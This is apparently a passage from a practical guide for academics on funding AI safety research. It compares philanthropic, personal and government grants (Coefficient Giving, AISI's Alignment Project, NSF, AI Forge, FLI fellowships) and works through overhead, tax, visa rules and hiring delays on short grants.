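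The university owns any intellectual property from the project, but the funders receive a permanent, royalty-free, worldwide licence that they can pass on to others. For most alignment research this matters little to the university, since the researchers intend to publish their papers and code anyway. It matters more for a method the university hopes to sell. A start-up could still buy a licence but not exclusive use, because the funders could license the same method to its competitors. AISI decides restrictions on publication case by case, depending on which funder pays. An academic who needs papers for a tenure review or a doctoral thesis should settle any restrictions before the university signs.

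The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host for the whole grant. If she moves to another university, the agreement ends. Other funders allow the usual transfer. Under its *Grant Policies & Procedures*, the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research asks the old university for a cheque for the unspent money and the new one for a budget. AISI describes no such procedure in its answers, so a researcher who is applying for jobs should ask whether the funders would make a new award at another university. A postdoc on the grant could also lose her salary when the lead applicant leaves.

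If the project cannot be completed, the funders hold a formal review and may stop payments or ask for part of the money back. Few philanthropic funders of AI safety have terms this strict.

Coefficient Giving also makes grants to universities, with lighter reporting requirements. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, programme officers mostly check progress by phone or by asking grantees directly. Some grants require written reports for legal reasons, but Coefficient Giving typically doesn't read them and advises grantees to spend minimal time on them.

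Coefficient Giving usually recommends a grant, and another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pays it. The award is not final until that body has finished its checks, but more than 99 per cent of recommended grants have gone through. The investigator should tell the research office which name to expect on the agreement, because the office may be confused about who is paying.

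By default, a Coefficient Giving award begins when the last party signs, and it does not cover earlier costs. Caltech's *Post-Award Grant Management Toolkit* describes this as typical of private funders but not of federal agencies. Caltech researchers cannot spend money that arrives before the official start date. An investigator who has already promised a postdoc a starting date should ask Coefficient Giving for a specific start date while it is still processing the grant.

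Most Coefficient Giving awards also have an end date, by which the university must have spent the money or formally committed it through a signed contract or purchase order. The university must return anything left unless Coefficient Giving grants an extension, which the university should request at least a month before the end date. Some awards have no end date, so the university can keep spending the money on the same project until it runs out. These awards are close to gifts in that respect, so they are worth asking for.

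### Personal grants

A personal grant is the simplest to apply for. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* requires a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV and any transcripts. People in any country and at any career stage can apply if they want to work on reducing catastrophic risks, especially from AI or engineered diseases. The programme pays for graduate study, postdocs, unpaid internships, independent study and periods between careers. Coefficient Giving aims to review applications within six weeks. In May 2026 it began a trial of several weeks in which it assessed them jointly with BlueDot Impact but kept the final decision.

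The funder's main condition is about other income. Under a policy from when it was still called Open Philanthropy, a grantee who takes a full-time job before the grant ends normally returns the money for the remaining time. If she takes a temporary paid job, the grant pauses, usually for up to six months in total. Part-time work extends the grant by one week for every 40 hours worked. In the funder's example, someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study works 20 hours a week elsewhere for the last two months. She can either study for a seventh month on the same money or return $5,000.

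These rules are stricter about time than those for a gift, but they leave the research much freer than a sponsored award does. Bryce Cai, a former start-up founder, received a grant to move into technical AI safety and planned to start with introductory projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship, he dropped that plan with Coefficient Giving's support and took the internship, which led to a full-time job. A university with agreed milestones under a sponsored award would have had to request a change. Coefficient Giving chose this example for its website, so it is probably more favourable than most.

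The Long-Term Future Fund, the best-known source of small personal grants in AI safety, closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $42,000 each. The fund's lead manager gives several reasons for the closure in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), including the number of other funders now and the legal work involved in unusual grants. Grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time.

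Its replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still pays individuals and is always open to applications. Grants are typically $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, says the fund will start with about $1 million, enough for roughly 24 grants of the old fund's average size, though he hopes to raise much more. He does not yet promise a response time and expects the first months to be slow. Delays are a real possibility, because the old fund's speed also varied. Around 2021, EA Funds said it typically replied within three weeks. For its 15 February 2025 deadline, the Long-Term Future Fund planned to answer by 31 March and pay most grants by 30 April.

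Most of the closed fund's remaining money will go to existing applications and other projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that lets several funders assess the same applications. Its first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, and individuals can apply.

A personal grantee has to handle several things that a university would otherwise do for her, including tax. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* says that many countries tax a grant as self-employment income if it is the recipient's main income. Money that only covers project expenses or tuition is often exempt. Applicants can include the cost of a tax adviser in their budgets, which is sensible for anyone moving between countries.

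Nobody deducts the tax on a personal grant in advance. The Getty, an arts foundation that also pays researchers directly, withholds nothing from payments to American residents and does not send them the usual tax forms, although the payments are taxable, according to its *US Citizen or Legal Permanent Resident Taxes*. A recipient who spends the whole grant during the year may owe thousands of dollars that she no longer has.

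Benefits are often the larger loss. A university employee usually has health insurance, pension contributions and paid leave, and may lose some or all of them if she resigns or takes unpaid leave. If she is a professor and stays in her job, many American universities let her do about one day a week of outside professional work and require her to report it. A personal grant for half her time would exceed that limit, so she would need leave or a reduced contract. She should ask for written approval before she accepts the money, especially if the funder expects to announce the grant.

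Visa rules can rule out a personal grant. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B visa can work only for the employer that sponsored the visa. The UK's Student visa does not allow self-employment. Studying on a stipend may not count as work under either country's visa rules, but that question would not be settled by the tax authorities treating the stipend as self-employment income. The university's international office or an immigration lawyer can answer it, preferably before the first payment.

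A researcher with a personal grant is also still bound by any employment contract with a university. Universities commonly claim inventions that their staff make as part of the job or with substantial use of university equipment, whoever pays for the work. A researcher who trains models on the university's cluster while funded by a personal grant may therefore not own the results, although academics usually keep the copyright in their papers.

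### What $100,000 is worth to a postdoc

Suppose $100,000 has to pay for one postdoc in the United States for a year, with nothing for computing or travel. The gift and the foundation award go through Harvard, on the same assumptions as before. Harvard's benefits, including its share of payroll tax, cost 30 per cent of salary. As an employee, the postdoc pays 7.65 per cent in payroll tax. With a personal grant, she pays self-employment tax of 15.3 per cent on 92.35 per cent of the money and buys health insurance for $9,000. The benefits rate and insurance price are illustrative round numbers.

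| | Gift | Foundation award | Personal grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead, including any paid through the professor's salary | $13,043 | $13,636 | $0 |
| Employer's benefits and payroll tax | $20,067 | $19,930 | $0 |
| Postdoc's pay | $66,890 | $66,434 | $100,000 |
| Her payroll or self-employment tax | $5,117 | $5,082 | $14,130 |
| Health insurance she buys | $0 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Left before income tax | $61,773 | $61,352 | $76,870 |

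The personal grant leaves her about $15,100 more than the gift, but nearly $6,000 of that replaces what Harvard would have spent on her pension and other benefits, beyond its payroll tax and $9,000 for insurance. The remaining $9,100 or so is the overhead she avoids, less the extra tax she pays as a self-employed person. The advantage would be larger if the grant counted as a fellowship that required no services in return, since US self-employment tax may then not apply. It would be smaller if her insurance cost more, as it easily could with a family.

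She also loses things that the table leaves out, such as an office, a library and the university's computers. These may be worth less than $9,100 if her research needs only a laptop, but access to a cluster could be worth several times that if she runs experiments on large models.

### Which form suits whom

A professor who wants a team needs the university to employ it, so her choice is between a gift and a sponsored award. A personal grant can make sense for a sabbatical. Coefficient Giving offers the example of a professor in machine learning or theoretical computer science who wants a year to explore AI safety. It prefers applicants who cannot find enough money elsewhere, so her case is stronger if her university pays only half her salary that year. She should also ask whether the funder would send the money through the university. Harvard accepts a funder's published overhead rate on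 sabbatical fellowships, so under a 10 per cent cap the overhead on $100,000 of salary and benefits would be at most $10,000, and she would keep her insurance and pension.

A postdoc can lead an Alignment Project grant only if her employment lasts as long as the project, which can run for up to two years. If she has nine months left on her contract, she would need the university to extend it, and the extension may depend on winning the grant. Under AISI's rule, she has to resolve this with her head of department. A personal grant avoids the problem, and Coefficient Giving lists postdocs among the things it funds. Often the best arrangement is for the university to appoint her as a visiting fellow, with access to its buildings and computers, while she receives the grant directly. She should get the insurance terms in writing, because universities may treat fellows differently from staff.

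Doctoral students usually have no employment contract, so AISI does not let them lead a project, though they can be paid as collaborators on someone else's project. Coefficient Giving does fund them personally. The legal scholar Cecil Abungu, for example, received a grant towards his doctorate at Cambridge so that he would not have to take other work to pay for it. Coefficient Giving also accepts teaching duties or limits on a student's research topic as reasons to replace existing funding.

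A student usually cannot combine such a grant with a teaching or research assistantship that covers the same costs, and she has to report any other award above $1,000. If she finishes early, she returns a proportional share of the grant, as far as her university's refund rules allow. She pays less tax than a postdoc would. According to Oregon State University's *Tax Liability for Graduate Fellowships*, American students pay no federal tax on scholarship money that covers qualified educational expenses, but do pay it on money for housing, food and travel.

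A personal grant is the obvious choice for researchers between posts, who have the fewest benefits to lose and the weakest claim to a university's support. Several of Coefficient Giving's examples describe people in this position, such as a recent physics PhD who wants six months to learn machine learning. The Alignment Project is also open to unaffiliated researchers and will usually pair them with an organisation that receives and manages the money. But it asks for evidence that applicants have already delivered relevant work, so it suits an experienced researcher who has just left a job better than someone changing fields.

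A person between posts should apply for jobs during the grant without worrying much about having to refund part of it. If she has $60,000 for a year and starts a full-time job after eight months, Coefficient Giving will by default ask for $20,000 back, the grant money for the four months when she will have a salary. She should keep unspent grant money in a separate account, along with the money she has set aside for tax. If she has already paid a year's rent in advance, the refund will be harder to pay.

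## Hiring students and postdocs on a short grant

An independent researcher with a personal grant can start work as soon as the money arrives, because the grant pays for her own time. A professor who wins money for a new post must first hire someone, and the grant period usually continues during the search. Twelve months of funding can therefore produce nearly a year of work from the independent researcher but only a few months from a new postdoc.

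University posts are also long compared with AI safety grants. A doctorate takes three to four years in Britain and often five or six in the United States, and a postdoc usually lasts one to three years. Most American doctoral programmes take applications around December, and students generally have until 15 April to accept an offer for the autumn. A professor whose grant arrives in May has missed that year's intake, so a new student would start about 16 months later, after a 12-month grant has ended.

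A student needs funding until she finishes. If the professor can pay for only one year out of five, the department has to cover the rest from teaching posts or its own funds, and it may prefer not to admit her.

### How long it takes to fill a post

In two recent job adverts, universities allowed more than six months for a postdoc to be hired and start work. The London School of Economics (LSE) advertised its *Research Officer in Economic Theory and AI Alignment* post, funded by an AISI grant, on 9 February 2026, closed applications on 1 March and set 1 September as the latest start date. King's College London advertised its *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Mechanism Design for AI Alignment* (2026) post on 24 February, with the same latest start date. Someone who is free could start sooner, but a September start suits people who finish their doctorates over the summer, and LSE accepts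 candidates who have nearly finished.

A search can also take more than one attempt. In October 2025, King's College London (2025) advertised for a postdoc, funded by Open Philanthropy, to work on detecting deception and other harmful intentions from the internal activity of language models. Applications were open for almost seven weeks. In March 2026, King's College London (2026) again advertised a post on the same grant, for two weeks and with a higher maximum salary. King's gave no reason, and it may simply have wanted a second postdoc. Both posts ended on 31 October 2027, so someone who started after the second advert would have up to five months less than someone who started after the first.

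Oxford advertised two similar posts in 2026, one funded by Open Philanthropy (University of Oxford, *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security*, 2026) and a more junior one (University of Oxford, *Research Assistant on AI Safety*, 2026). The last column of the table assumes that the new researcher starts five months after the advert.

| Post | Advertised | Post ends | Months between | Months of work |
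|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London, language models, first advert | 3 October 2025 | 31 October 2027 | 25 | 20 |
| King's College London, language models, second advert | 4 March 2026 | 31 October 2027 | 20 | 15 |
| University of Oxford, AI and security | 4 February 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 23 | 18 |
| LSE, economics and alignment | 9 February 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 23 | 18 |
| King's College London, mechanism design | 24 February 2026 | 29 February 2028 | 24 | 19 |
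| University of Oxford, research assistant | 11 August 2026 | 1 October 2027 | 14 | 9 |

The posts in all six adverts end on a fixed date, so each month spent hiring shortens the postdoc's employment by a month. The Oxford Martin School is instead offering a two-year fixed-term post in AI verification and governance. If the two years begin when the researcher starts, slow hiring delays the work but does not shorten it.

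### The Alignment Project's duration rules

When AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, it recommended projects of four to six months and would consider longer ones case by case, according to the first version of its answers to applicants. UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says AISI excluded long-term equipment and training because the projects would be short and teams should already have the skills they needed. AISI also wanted spending on software and cloud computing to be in proportion to four to six months. These rules suit a laboratory whose experienced staff have time to spare, but a new doctoral student spends much of her first year in training.

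The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* told applicants to expect a decision between 5 and 19 November, sign the agreement within a week and hold a first project meeting within two weeks of signing. A six-month project approved on 5 November would have started by 26 November and ended by 26 May 2026. If the professor had advertised a post on 26 November and hiring had taken as long as LSE allowed, the postdoc would have arrived in mid-June, three weeks after the project ended.

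Applicants raised concerns about hiring at a webinar on 11 August. One objected that a start two weeks after the decision left no time to recruit, and that any delay would use up project time. Another asked whether to budget for the professor's own time instead of postdocs. Someone also asked about new faculty members who were still hiring.

UK AISI published revised answers on 13 August, four weeks before the deadline. The recommended length of four to six months now applied only to projects that AISI funded directly, and projects in general could last 6 to 24 months. Applicants could build recruitment into their timelines, and AISI would not reject a strong proposal solely because it needed time to hire. AISI still preferred a prompt start but would try to accommodate a later one, such as March 2026, if the applicant explained why it was essential. It had no preference between paying professors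 and paying postdocs. It would also pay doctoral students to work on the project while it lasted, but did not intend to fund a full four-year PhD.

The new answers removed most of the difficulty for postdocs but did little for a professor who wanted to take on a new student, since even 24 months covers only half of a four-year doctorate. Applicants also applied to a coalition of funders, so they might not know whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or another member would pay, and therefore which recommendation applied. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists duration among the things AISI considers in funding decisions, but does not state whether a shorter project has an advantage.

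Several winners have longer projects than AISI first recommended. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen announced two years of funding for five full-time researchers on a project under three principal investigators. The LSE and King's posts also run well beyond six months. These examples may not be typical of the 60 or so awards, because a four-month project would be unlikely to produce a job advert.

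AISI's Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, also set a first meeting within two weeks of signing (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*).

### What a 12-month grant leaves for research

Twelve months is a realistic length for an AI safety grant. UK AISI expected projects funded by its earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants to produce results over 12 months, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track had a 12-month limit.

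Suppose a professor uses a grant to hire one new postdoc, on these assumptions:

- The grant starts when the last party signs, and its end date is fixed.
- The professor needs one month to get the post approved and advertised, and the postdoc starts five months after that.
- The postdoc takes two months to learn the project's code and the relevant literature.
- She spends half of her last four months looking for her next job.

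| Months | 12-month grant | 24-month grant | 36-month grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the post | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Postdoc's contract | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Learning the project | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Looking for a job | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Research | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| Research if the grant starts on her first day | 8 | 20 | 32 |

The losses are the same whatever the length of the grant:

research months = grant length − 6 − 2 − 2

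A 36-month grant is three times as long as a 12-month grant but produces 13 times as much research. On the 12-month grant, the postdoc spends four of her six paid months learning the project or looking for her next job, so only a third of her salary pays for research, compared with 87 per cent on the 36-month grant.

These figures depend heavily on the speed of hiring. If the professor already has a candidate and can fill the post in three months, the 12-month grant produces five months of research. The time spent on the job search could also be shorter or longer. A postdoc who expects a renewal may not look for another job, while one with a six-month contract may start looking in her first week.

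A short grant suits a doctoral student even less well. If a 36-month grant starts in January, the professor can choose from that winter's applicants, and the student arrives in September with 28 months of funding left. If it starts in May, the student arrives 16 months later with 20 months left. The professor then has to find money for the other 40 months of a five-year doctorate, which is about $133,000 at a stipend of $40,000 a year, plus tuition.

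### Ways round the problem

The quickest way to staff a short grant is to use people who are already in the group. The team for the King's project on language models includes a doctoral student from the professor's laboratory. Someone like her needs no recruitment and may already know the methods, so a 12-month grant can pay for close to 12 months of work. However, the project takes time from whatever she was doing before. If another funder was paying her, that funder has to agree to the change, and a student also has to fit the new work into her thesis. New assistant professors can't do this because they have no group yet.

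Professors can also charge their own time to a grant. Suppose, as before, that a professor costs $250,000 a year, and that a postdoc earns $80,000 plus 30 per cent in benefits. A fifth of the professor's time for a year costs $50,000 and provides 2.4 months of research. Hiring the postdoc on a 12-month grant costs $52,000 and provides two months. The professor is slightly better value on the short grant, at about $20,800 per month of research compared with $26,000 for the postdoc. On a 36-month grant, the postdoc's research costs $10,000 a month, less than half as much as the professor's.

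This calculation holds only if the professor has the time. With a teaching buyout, the grant pays her department to replace her on a course. Departments set the price, and some don't allow buyouts. They plan their teaching months ahead, so a grant that starts in January may not free the professor until the autumn. A funder that does not pay for teaching, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation, may refuse to cover a buyout.

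Bridge funds are university or discretionary money that pays a salary before a grant starts or between two grants. Bridging the same postdoc for three months would cost $26,000, which the professor loses if the next grant never arrives. Advertising early is much cheaper, and a professor can often do it as soon as a funder recommends the grant, provided the university agrees and the advert makes clear that the post depends on the money. The risk is small with Coefficient Giving because nearly all recommended grants go through, but the postdoc should not start before the grant does.

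Most short grants would benefit from a no-cost extension, which moves the end date without adding money. If the budget included 12 months of salary and the postdoc started in month seven, half of the salary will be unspent when the grant ends. A six-month extension would double her contract and increase her research time from two months to eight. However, funders usually consider extensions near the end of a grant, so the professor can at first promise only six months of employment. Strong candidates with other offers are likely to decline, especially if they would have to move to another country.

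AISI is stricter about extensions than Coefficient Giving. It requires projects to finish within the time set in the agreement and asks the university to report any risk of delay. It also does not accept contingency costs in the budget, so a professor can't set money aside for a slow search and should include the recruitment period in the original plan.

Joining two grants gives the best result if it works. Two separate 12-month grants, each with a new postdoc, together produce four months of research. One postdoc working on both in succession produces 14 months. But the professor has to write the second application before the first project has produced many results, and the two topics must be close enough for one person to do both. AISI allowed applicants to combine its money with other funding if they declared it. It would also consider requests for more money that included a rationale,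 a budget and an assessment of the likely impact, but did not guarantee any.

Several of the adverts mention a possible extension if more funding arrives. This leaves much of the risk with the postdoc, who may turn down other jobs while she waits for the professor's next grant.

### Fellowships that last as long as the post

Some funders pay for a whole doctorate or postdoc. The best-known fellowships of this kind in AI safety are the Vitalik Buterin fellowships. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a doctoral fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and a $10,000 fund for costs such as travel and computing. The stipend is $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada.

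The last deadline, 21 November 2025, was shortly before those of most American doctoral programmes, and the institute reimbursed shortlisted candidates for up to five university application fees. Existing students could apply if they had no other funding for this work.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* offer a stipend of $80,000 a year in the same three countries, and another $10,000 for research costs. University at Albany's *The Vtalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* gives the maximum length as three years and notes that applicants need a mentor. A fellow who arrives with three years of funding doesn't lose six months to recruitment, so on the earlier assumptions she would have 32 months for research.

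These fellowships do not help a professor who wants to choose her own team, because the candidate applies and can take the money elsewhere. The institute lists only 15 technical PhD fellows, eight from 2022 and two from 2025, and four postdocs.

Unusually, a fellow must also give half of her gross pay, including stock, to a charity that she and the institute agree on if she takes a job within two years of the fellowship at a company racing to build AI of human level or beyond without pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. This matters to machine learning students because these companies are among the main employers in their field.

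The Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. A student who hopes to start in 2027 will need another source of funding, such as her department or Coefficient Giving's career development grants. Some professors have received three-year grants from Open Philanthropy, which are long enough for a postdoc but not for an American doctorate.

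### Why funders make short grants

One reason for short grants is that AI research moves quickly. If a professor plans three years of experiments on the weaknesses of current language models, newer models may not have those weaknesses by the time she finishes. A funder can move its money to a more urgent problem more easily if it pays for one year at a time than if it makes a long commitment. For example, a student who received a five-year fellowship from the Future of Life Institute in 2025 has funding until about 2030, whatever the institute decides about the programme.

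Short grants also let funders try out researchers they don't know. AISI invited applications from researchers who were only beginning to explore alignment, and some will prove unsuited to it. A funder can support three professors for a year each for roughly the budget of one postdoc for three years, then renew the best grants.

Academics can reply that this comparison leaves out hiring. If all three professors have to recruit, the three short grants produce six months of research from 18 months of salary, while the single long grant produces 26 months from 30. If all three already have suitable people, the short grants may produce nearly three years of research in total, and the funder has tried three groups. Short grants therefore work well for established groups and badly for new ones, but new professors are often the people a funder most wants to test.

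A one-year trial also gives the funder little to judge. On the assumptions above, the postdoc on a 12-month grant starts looking for another job at the end of month eight, two months after she arrives. To keep her, the funder would have to decide on a renewal by then, before she has done any research. With a 24-month grant, the funder would have until the end of month 20 to decide, when she has done a year of research.

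The speed of the field is a stronger argument for short grants in some projects than in others. A test of one model's behaviour can go out of date within months, so a short grant to an existing team is sensible. The LSE postdoc, however, will prove results in game theory about how people can control AI systems, which do not depend on which model is newest. Even in experimental work, a funder could pay for three years of a researcher's time and let her change models or questions as the field moves, but it would have to trust her more than a project grant usually requires.

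## Applying to government programmes for AI safety research

Academics generally have less trouble with overhead and hiring on a government grant than on a philanthropic one. US agencies pay the university's negotiated overhead rate, and UKRI pays 80 per cent of the full cost. Standard research grants often last three years or more, which is long enough to employ a postdoc properly. Promotion committees also tend to value these competitive grants because outside experts review the proposals, so an award is evidence of a researcher's standing even to a committee that doesn't know the funder.

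Governments have run only a few programmes specifically for AI safety, and most lacked at least one of these advantages. The only one with all three, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), took its last applications in January 2024.

| Programme | Largest grant | Length | Overhead | Who chose the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $1.5m | Up to 3 or 4 years | Negotiated rate | NSF, after outside peer review |
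| AI Forge (US) | $1.5m in the first round | 12 months | Allowed, within the $1.5m | A governing council, after a pitch |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | £200,000 | About 12 months | UKRI's usual rules | AISI, after outside peer review |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £1m, sometimes more | 4 to 6 months in the cost guidance, up to 24 in AISI's later answers to applicants | Nil, 20% of labour costs or a calculated figure | AISI and its partners, after expert review |

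### The National Science Foundation's programme

NSF announced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). A "Foundation" project could cost up to $800,000 in total and last up to three years. A "Synergy" project could cost up to $1.5 million and last up to four years, but it had to include experiments on an actual system with a machine-learning component.

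NSF set no limit on overhead, so universities could charge their negotiated rates and professors had no shortfall to make up. It also banned voluntary cost sharing, in which a university promises some of its own money to make a proposal more attractive. This prevented rich universities from outbidding poor ones.

Full overhead doesn't give the professor more to spend, however, because the limit on each award included overhead. At a university with a 55 per cent rate, if all the direct costs count, an $800,000 award divides like this:

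direct costs = $800,000 ÷ 1.55 = $516,129

overhead = $800,000 − $516,129 = $283,871

An $800,000 grant from a foundation that pays overhead of 10 per cent of direct costs leaves $727,273 for research, about $211,000 more than a grant of the same size that pays full overhead. But the university would be about $327,000 short of its full overhead, and it might ask the professor to find some of that. Full overhead mainly benefits the university, but it also helps the professor because the research office has no reason to object to the budget.

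Open Philanthropy, one of the programme's philanthropic partners, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. If NSF spent the grant on the same terms as its own money, universities with a 55 per cent overhead rate could have claimed almost $1.8 million of it as overhead, compared with at most about $455,000 under Open Philanthropy's own 10 per cent cap. In return for the extra cost, Open Philanthropy got NSF's peer review and, if its $5 million was part of the $20 million, three dollars of government money for every dollar of its own.

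NSF ran the review and decided who received the money. Its two partners could only observe and read the anonymous reviews and panel summaries, and their employees could not take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF normally sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts, so a professor who won one of these awards could describe it to a promotion committee as an ordinary NSF grant.

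Applying took more work than it does for most philanthropic grants. There was no preliminary stage, so every applicant wrote a full proposal with a project description of up to 15 pages. It had to include separate sections on the system's components, the case for its safety, the plan for establishing that safety and the method of validation. NSF returned proposals that lacked any of these sections without reviewing them. Research on interpreting the internal workings of models was eligible, but research on protecting systems against attackers was not, nor was work that made a system safer only by making it more accurate.

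NSF tries to decide within six months. Applicants who met the 26 May 2023 deadline could expect an answer by late November, after which a separate office still had to check the budget and issue the award. Professors who promised someone a job before the award was issued did so at their own risk. Award holders had to attend an annual meeting, report every year, and submit a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the end date. NSF shared the project reports with its philanthropic partners.

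In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects at 15 institutions, or about $990,000 per project. Only two projects were plainly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, was theoretical work on keeping such systems to their intended behaviour. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was on methods of checking systems that generate sequences. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The University of Virginia, for example, planned to test driving software in rare situations likely to make it fail.

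All of these fitted NSF's description, but many were not closely related to the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy cares most about. A philanthropist who funds a government programme can expect this, since the agency's reviewers apply the agency's criteria. An academic in robotics or control engineering probably had a better chance in this programme than with a specialist AI safety funder.

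NSF appears to have made awards in the second round too. CPS-VO, an online community for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a George Mason University project with the programme's initials in its title. Its award number begins with 24, which normally indicates fiscal year 2024. The programme has not reopened since, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "archived". No later NSF programme has offered long awards specifically for AI safety.

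### AI Forge

The closest American successor is AI Forge, which NSF runs with DARPA, the US military's research agency. They announced it on 1 June 2026, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), and developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing. It covers three subjects:

- interpretability, or making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people
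- control, or keeping models within known limits and under human oversight
- adversarial robustness, or making systems withstand deliberate attack

The purpose of AI Forge is national security, though many AI safety researchers already work on the subjects it covers. Companies and government agencies agreed on 15 research challenges for the programme, and NSF and DARPA plan to revisit them every six months. An academic's research question therefore has to fit one of the current challenges.

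In a letter to universities, DARPA's programme manager for AI Forge described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). In the first round, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including overhead, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website. If overhead is 55 per cent of all direct costs, that leaves about $968,000 for research. Applicants list the computing they need separately, and it does not come out of the main budget, which helps groups that run large experiments.

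The twelve-month limit causes the same hiring problem as a short philanthropic grant. On the earlier assumptions, a postdoc whom the professor recruits after the award would do only two months of research. AI Forge also expects teams to be nearly final by the time of the award. The principal investigator has to spend at least 20 per cent of her time on the project, though the budget can pay for that time and for someone to take over her teaching. If employing her costs $250,000 a year, 20 per cent of her time comes to $50,000, plus $27,500 of overhead. An established group with students and postdocs ready to start can use this money well, but a new assistant professor probably can't.

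Other terms are unusual for academic research:

- A university can submit only one abstract per round. If several arrive, only the first that meets the rules gets an evaluation, so a professor should ask the research office early whether a colleague is applying.
- The abstract is up to five pages long and needs a signed endorsement from the university's administration. Some teams then present their ideas at a "Pitch Day", and the university generally pays for the travel.
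- A governing council chooses the winners. This may count for less with a promotion committee than an NSF panel would.
- The university signs a subcontract with Riverside Research, the organisation that administers the projects, so the research office will need to read its terms.
- Researchers should release their results under a permissive open-source licence.
- Principal investigators and co-investigators must be US citizens or permanent residents.

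The last condition excludes many academics in American AI departments. A professor on an H-1B visa may work on a project as a researcher or technical lead but cannot be an investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must also submit extra forms, and the organisers must approve them before the pitch. A professor whose students are mostly from abroad may struggle to assemble a team in time.

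By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined, but no projects were active. The first round had closed, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* said the next schedule would appear on the programme's portal. New calls are expected about every six months, so the second is likely in early 2027. Universities that did not apply or were not selected in the first round can still take part.

### AISI's smaller grants

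AISI's first grant scheme, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, funded research on how society can cope with AI, for instance in financial markets or health care, rather than on making the models themselves safer. It offered up to £200,000 per project. AISI chose 20 projects, so the scheme cost at most £4 million.

These were the AISI grants most like ordinary British research funding. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, and Innovate UK ran the review. Academic applicants followed EPSRC's usual cost guidance. The project lead had to work in the UK, though up to 30 per cent of the money could go to partners abroad. The university kept any intellectual property, provided it shared the results and released software under an open-source licence.

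Outside reviewers assessed the applications first, and AISI reserved the right to choose part of the shortlist at random. Funders sometimes do this when reviewers cannot separate proposals of similar quality. An expert panel then advised AISI, which made the final decision. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first, but those shortlisted found out in mid-December 2024 and had to supply a detailed budget by 9 January. Most British university offices close for part of that period, so it was worth preparing the detailed budget before the shortlist was announced.

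The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a second phase with larger grants for the most promising subjects. At the end of May 2026, its grants page still listed only the original 20 projects, which were under way.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is for universities and non-profits in any country. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest and hear within two to four weeks whether they are shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks on the full application with the help of an AISI researcher, and AISI decides within another four weeks. The process should take eight to ten weeks, compared with about six months at NSF.

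Proposals must be for research that would not happen without the grant, so a professor who already has money for part of the project should explain what AISI's funding would add. The fund's instructions were still online at the end of May 2026 but had no closing date, so applicants should confirm that the fund is still open before writing a proposal.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger than AISI's earlier schemes. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, so at most 7.5 per cent of all applicants succeeded, compared with 59 per cent of those shortlisted. The two-stage process spared about seven in eight applicants from writing a full proposal, which a single-stage call such as NSF's would have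 required.

The winners came from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how incentives and rules could help people control AI systems. The safety plan that NSF required for a learning-enabled system would have been very hard for an economist to write.

#### Who pays

Another £12 million on top of the original £15 million or so brought the total to £27 million, or £450,000 per project on average. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. The other supporters are:

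- **Governments and public research bodies:** the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, UKRI, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft
- **Philanthropic and private funders:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

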